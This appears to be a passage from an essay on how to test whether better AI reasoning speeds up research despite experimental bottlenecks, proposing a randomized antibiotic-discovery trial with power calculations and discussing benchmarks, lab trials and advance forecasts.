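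Between August and October 2026, METR tried to measure the rate of progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and unreleased models and interviewing its staff. According to Globaia's summary of the review, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. So the rate of progress has probably about doubled, while the amount of code has grown to 45 times what it was.

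Progress can also speed up for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did far less of the research than it does now. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

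METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up. To estimate σ from that speed-up, an economist would also need to know how much computing power Anthropic's researchers had for experiments in each period.

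## Designing a test that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that doesn't depend on companies publishing such records. They would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each one improves AI software. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise the amount of labour, though they warn that this would be expensive, and Whitfill and Wu plan trials to estimate σ. These experiments mostly vary the amount of thinking that goes into research, but measuring the return to reasoning requires varying the quality of that thinking. Researchers also have to vary the experimental resources separately, to find out whether a shortage of one limits the use of the other.

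### A year at the antibiotic institute

The early stage of antibiotic discovery is a good field for this test. Someone has to make and test real compounds, but bacteria grow overnight, so results arrive quickly. Mathematics is less suitable because it has few experiments to vary, and a new medicine takes too long to reach patients.

Suppose the institute collects molecules that kill bacteria weakly and that nobody has written about. Each project tries to improve one of them over ten five-week rounds, so the test lasts about a year. In each round, an AI model chooses which compounds to try, and robots make and test them. Half of the projects use an old model and half use a much better new one. Within each half, some projects may test 10 compounds a round and others 100. Each project is assigned to one of these four groups at random.

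Everything else stays the same. Both models can search the same library of papers and have the same time to think between rounds, and the technicians don't know which model sent the instructions. Every project gets ten rounds, so all have the same number of chances to learn from their results. The new model probably knows more chemistry, so the institute adds a fifth group in which the new model works at low reasoning effort. If it loses most of its lead in that group, the lead came mainly from reasoning.

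The institute also decides in advance to measure the number of chemically distinct compounds that kill five named resistant strains at a set dose without harming human cells. A second laboratory repeats the tests without knowing who designed the compounds. The analysis uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so nearly every project needs to find at least one such compound.

### The results each side should expect

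If reasoning (R) and experiments (E) matter equally, Jones's averaging formula becomes

output = [(R^θ + E^θ) / 2]^(1/θ)

The table shows how many times as many compounds a project should find, compared with the old model and few tests.

| What changes | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning doubles | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning rises tenfold | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| Tests rise tenfold | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
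| Both rise tenfold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With strong bottlenecks (θ = −1), a tenfold better model finds 1.82 times as many compounds when tests are scarce and 5.5 times as many (10/1.82) when they are plentiful. If reasoning can replace experiments (θ = 1), the better model's advantage is larger when tests are scarce. In the middle case (θ = 0), it finds 3.16 times as many compounds whether tests are scarce or plentiful.

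The institute has to vary the tests because one comparison between the models would be ambiguous. A gain of 1.82 could mean either that θ is −1 and the inputs matter equally, or that θ is 0 and reasoning has only about a quarter of the weight. More tests would have a different effect in each case.

Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a better reasoner learns more from every test. Suppose the new model reasons ten times as well and also learns ten times as much from each compound. Even at θ = −1, it would make ten times as many discoveries, whether tests were scarce or plentiful. Someone who looked only at whether the advantage grew with more tests would wrongly conclude θ was 0, so the size of the advantage matters too.

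People who believe in strong bottlenecks should accept that they were wrong about this field if the new model at least triples the finds with few tests and its advantage doesn't grow with more tests. Those on the other side should accept that they were wrong if the model less than doubles the finds with few tests and its advantage is several times larger with many.

### How many projects it takes

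Projects vary for reasons unrelated to the model, so the institute needs enough of them to see the pattern. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

projects per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (difference in logarithms)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. SD is the standard deviation of log output. A value of 1 means about two-thirds of projects find between 0.37 and 2.7 times as many compounds as a typical one.

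If reasoning doubles, the institute has to distinguish a 1.33-fold gain from a 1.41-fold gain. Their natural logarithms differ by only 0.059, so it needs about 4,500 projects per group. If reasoning rises tenfold, about 51 projects per group are enough, because the gains to distinguish are 1.82-fold and 3.16-fold, and their logarithms differ by 0.55.

Differences between people are probably too small for this test. Even people with perfect Olympiad scores published only about twice as many papers as those with average scores, and a test that relied on gaps of that size would need thousands of laboratories. AI models differ much more. They can also start each project with no memory of earlier ones, so the institute can give the same molecule to all four groups, whereas a chemist would remember it. If the choice of molecule accounts for three-quarters of the variation, 13 molecules can replace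 the 51 projects in each group.

Fifty-one per group still leaves considerable uncertainty. A measured gain of 3.16 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 2.1 to 4.7, which would support the doubling that the strong claim requires. A measured gain of 1.82 would have an interval of 1.2 to 2.7, which would count against the middle case but not rule out a doubling.

### What "ten times as good" means

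The institute can measure a tenfold increase in testing by counting compounds, but it has no comparable unit for reasoning. If it called the new model ten times as good because the model had found ten times as much, the test would be circular.

Economists who study how children acquire skills have the same difficulty. *Early Investment Snowballs for Low-Skill Children* (2026) points out that data can't separately identify the scale of the inputs, how far they complement each other and the curvature of the formula. Suppose a formula with θ = −0.5 fits the data. If we replace both inputs by their square roots, so that a hundredfold rise becomes a tenfold one, a formula with θ = −1 whose result is then squared fits equally well. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) shows that researchers can sometimes infer the relative scale of skill and investment, but only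 because they assume a formula that gives both the same exponent.

Stretching the scales in this way changes the size of θ but not its sign. The institute can therefore use the four-group design to find out whether the new model's percentage advantage grows with more tests, without deciding how many times better the model is. The answer depends on how the institute measures output, which is another reason to fix the outcome beforehand. To estimate a ceiling, though, the institute needs the size of θ and therefore a scale.

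One option is to ask how many copies of the old model would do as well as one copy of the new one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a rough exchange rate from earlier studies of the trade-off between training a model and running it for longer. By their estimate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. "Ten times as good" would then mean a lead of 8 to 15 points, and the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would be equivalent to having about 11 to 120 times as many copies.

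It may also be that no number of copies can make up for weaker reasoning. Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers, and note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve little. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier avoids counting copies, but it measures reasoning by the experiments that reasoning saves, and those savings are part of what the institute wants to find out.

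It is better to set the scale before the main test, using separate problems that need no new experiments, such as finding the error in a published analysis. If ten attempts by the old model, with a reliable checker picking the best, do as well as one by the new model, the institute can call the new model ten times as good. On other problems the ratio might be three, or no number of attempts by the old model might be enough. The institute should therefore publish results for named pairs of models as well as any estimate of θ.

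For some forecasts, the scale used to measure capability doesn't matter. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the feedback from better AI to better research doesn't depend on the units. If every point on the index became two points, each point would add half as much to research, but each improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points, so the product of the two effects would stay the same.

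### Jones's plan for using benchmarks

Few institutes can spare a hundred projects or more, so evidence that is easier to collect would help. Jones proposes getting it from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers already give their AI models. His own model uses three numbers for each field: the share of tasks AI can do, AI's cost advantage at those tasks, and θ.

To find them, researchers would choose an outcome and list every task that leads to it. They would then have people and AI attempt each task and compare successes per dollar. The tasks that AI does more cheaply make up its share. Finally, they would improve the work on some tasks, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much the final outcome improves. If perfect data cleaning hardly increases the number of correct studies, for example, θ is low.

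Jones's early example is PaperBench (2025), in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divided the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. It also measured how well people did, and how long the people and the agents took. The best agent completed 21 per cent of the tasks.

If every task took an equal share of a human team's budget and AI did those 21 per cent perfectly for free, the team could go at most 1.6 times as fast, according to Jones's formula with θ = −1. If AI did 90 per cent, the limit would be 100 times. A forecast based on this method is therefore no more reliable than its latest measurement of AI's share, and the 21 per cent comes from early 2025. Newer TasteVal results from Jaffe and Sherburn, who helped to build PaperBench, don't update that figure because TasteVal measures a different skill.

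*RECLAIM* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Claims may be a better unit than tasks for measuring bottlenecks, because an agent that gets nine of ten steps right scores 90 per cent on a list of tasks but may have no result without the tenth. Jones would expect teams to respond to such risks by adding checks, so it matters a great deal whether AI can check its own work.

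A paper describes the route that worked, so any benchmark based on published papers leaves out the choice of question and most of the dead ends. Good reasoning may save the most time in those parts of research.

### Assigning models to laboratories by lot

Most scientists will use AI as an assistant for some time, so the institute's test should have a counterpart in ordinary laboratories. Trials with programmers suggest that the effect may depend on experience. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to a coding assistant increased completed tasks by about 26 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more. The trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down used experienced developers working on code they knew well. Organisers should therefore group laboratories by experience before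 assigning them at random, so that both sides have the same mix.

A 26 per cent gain is hard to detect in noisy data. With a standard deviation of 1, detecting it takes about 290 laboratories per group, and estimating θ would take more.

Trials of that size are feasible if the outcome is easy to record. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emailed authors AI-written comments on 15,542 randomly chosen preprints and sent nothing about 15,478 others. Over the next month, the comments raised the number of revised versions by 12.55 per cent, from roughly 4 to 4.5 per hundred papers. The effect was concentrated among less experienced authors and those outside English-speaking countries. But revising a paper is very different from making a discovery. And because the control group received no email, some authors may have revised their papers simply because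 the message reminded them to.

Keeping the groups different is harder in a trial that lasts months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group can easily use AI tools on their own. It recommends giving both groups the same interface and defining compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool for more than 80 per cent of tasks. It also warns that having AI may motivate people more, which would look like a gain in productivity.

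Comparing two models would reduce these problems. Every laboratory would get an assistant that looked the same, and only the organisers would know which laboratories had the better model. Some scientists would guess which model they had, but few would feel left out. Like Hong and colleagues' trial, this one would measure the benefit of a better adviser. A shortage of equipment could hide that benefit, so the organisers should also randomly vary laboratories' experimental budgets.

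### Breakthroughs and reorganisation

A year may be too short to see the results that matter most, major discoveries of the kind Amodei counts. These are rare, and a hundred projects will probably produce none. If one project in a thousand led to a breakthrough and better reasoning doubled that chance, the institute would need about 23,500 projects per group to detect the difference directly.

Ordinary results can hint at how often exceptional ones occur. If log output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about one project in 700 does at least twenty times as well as a typical one. Doubling every project's output makes results that good nearly eight times as common, so a modest average gain could accompany a large rise in exceptional results. But this assumes that the bell curve holds far out in the tail, and breakthroughs may depend on a kind of originality that ordinary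 projects never use and that the submissions in TasteVal lacked.

Some of this evidence has to come from outside the one-year test. Mathematicians can count solutions to famous problems, and historians can test models trained only on old texts. The institute could also let some projects choose their own questions and, years later, ask a panel to rank the results without knowing which model was involved. For now, a small gain in the one-year test would be evidence against fast progress on ordinary problems but would leave the question of breakthroughs open.

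A trial needs to run longer if laboratories adapt slowly, because the largest gains may come only after they reorganise, as happened when factories adopted electric motors. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* notes that when AI makes ideas easier to try, scientists may test speculative ones they would otherwise have dropped. A trial that times a fixed list of tasks would not measure this effect.

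The institute could keep some laboratories in their groups for three more years and let them move money, hire different people and choose new methods. If reorganisation matters, the gap between the groups should widen each year. The trial would always have to compare the newest available model with one released a fixed time earlier, since the original pair would soon be obsolete. If the gap stopped widening even though laboratories were free to change, the argument from slow adaptation would be much weaker.

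### Forecasts written down beforehand

People can explain away almost any result once they have seen it, so both sides should publish their predictions first. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered advance predictions for Hong and colleagues' trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers the forecasts of 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

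The median forecast was that 27 per cent of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. The virologists' median was 40 per cent and the superforecasters' 16 per cent. Expertise in the field didn't guarantee good forecasts, though the groups were small.

The forecasters also said how hypothetical results of a later trial would change their views. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Asking for such estimates before funding an experiment shows whether its result would change anyone's mind. After the real results came out, Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters agreed much more about the risk, but by then they had also seen one another's answers.

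METR (2025) used the same method for AI research in a pilot where 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the pace of progress under several hypothetical test results. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts' median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective computing power by 2029 was 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the superforecasters.

The test needs questions on which the two sides disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that both groups made similar forecasts on most questions. Next year's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about who is right in the long run.

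At the antibiotic institute, a good question is whether the new model's advantage with few tests will be below 2.4, about halfway between 1.82 and 3.16 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one side gives that a 70 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent. If the advantage is below 2.4, an undecided reader should raise their confidence in the first side from 50 to 78 per cent. If both sides give it a 50 per cent chance, the result can't settle their dispute and they should choose another question.

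Forecasts already differ enough to supply such questions. For drug development, Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who says that AI could cut drug design from years to months or even weeks. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will cause large advances in the process of science within ten years. For AI research, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

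The table's figures for AI research are based on unlimited reasoning and today's computing power. The lower figures for drugs are Jones's general upper limits for AI that becomes perfect at tasks machines already do.

| Field | Prediction if bottlenecks are strong | Prediction if reasoning can get round them | Result that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Jones also expects enormous gains, but checking, understanding or a shortage of good questions may limit later progress | Each better model solves more of the important problems at the same cost, and helps to pose new ones | Successive models' results on a fixed list of problems with equal budgets, and how often later work uses the solutions |
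| AI research | Progress at most about 6 times as fast (θ = −0.4) | Progress up to about 30 times as fast (θ = −0.2), or more | Whether a better model's percentage advantage grows when it gets ten times the computing power for experiments |
| Drug development | Progress 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast, with human trials setting the pace | Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | The share of new drugs that pass human trials, now about one in ten, and the years from first design to approval |
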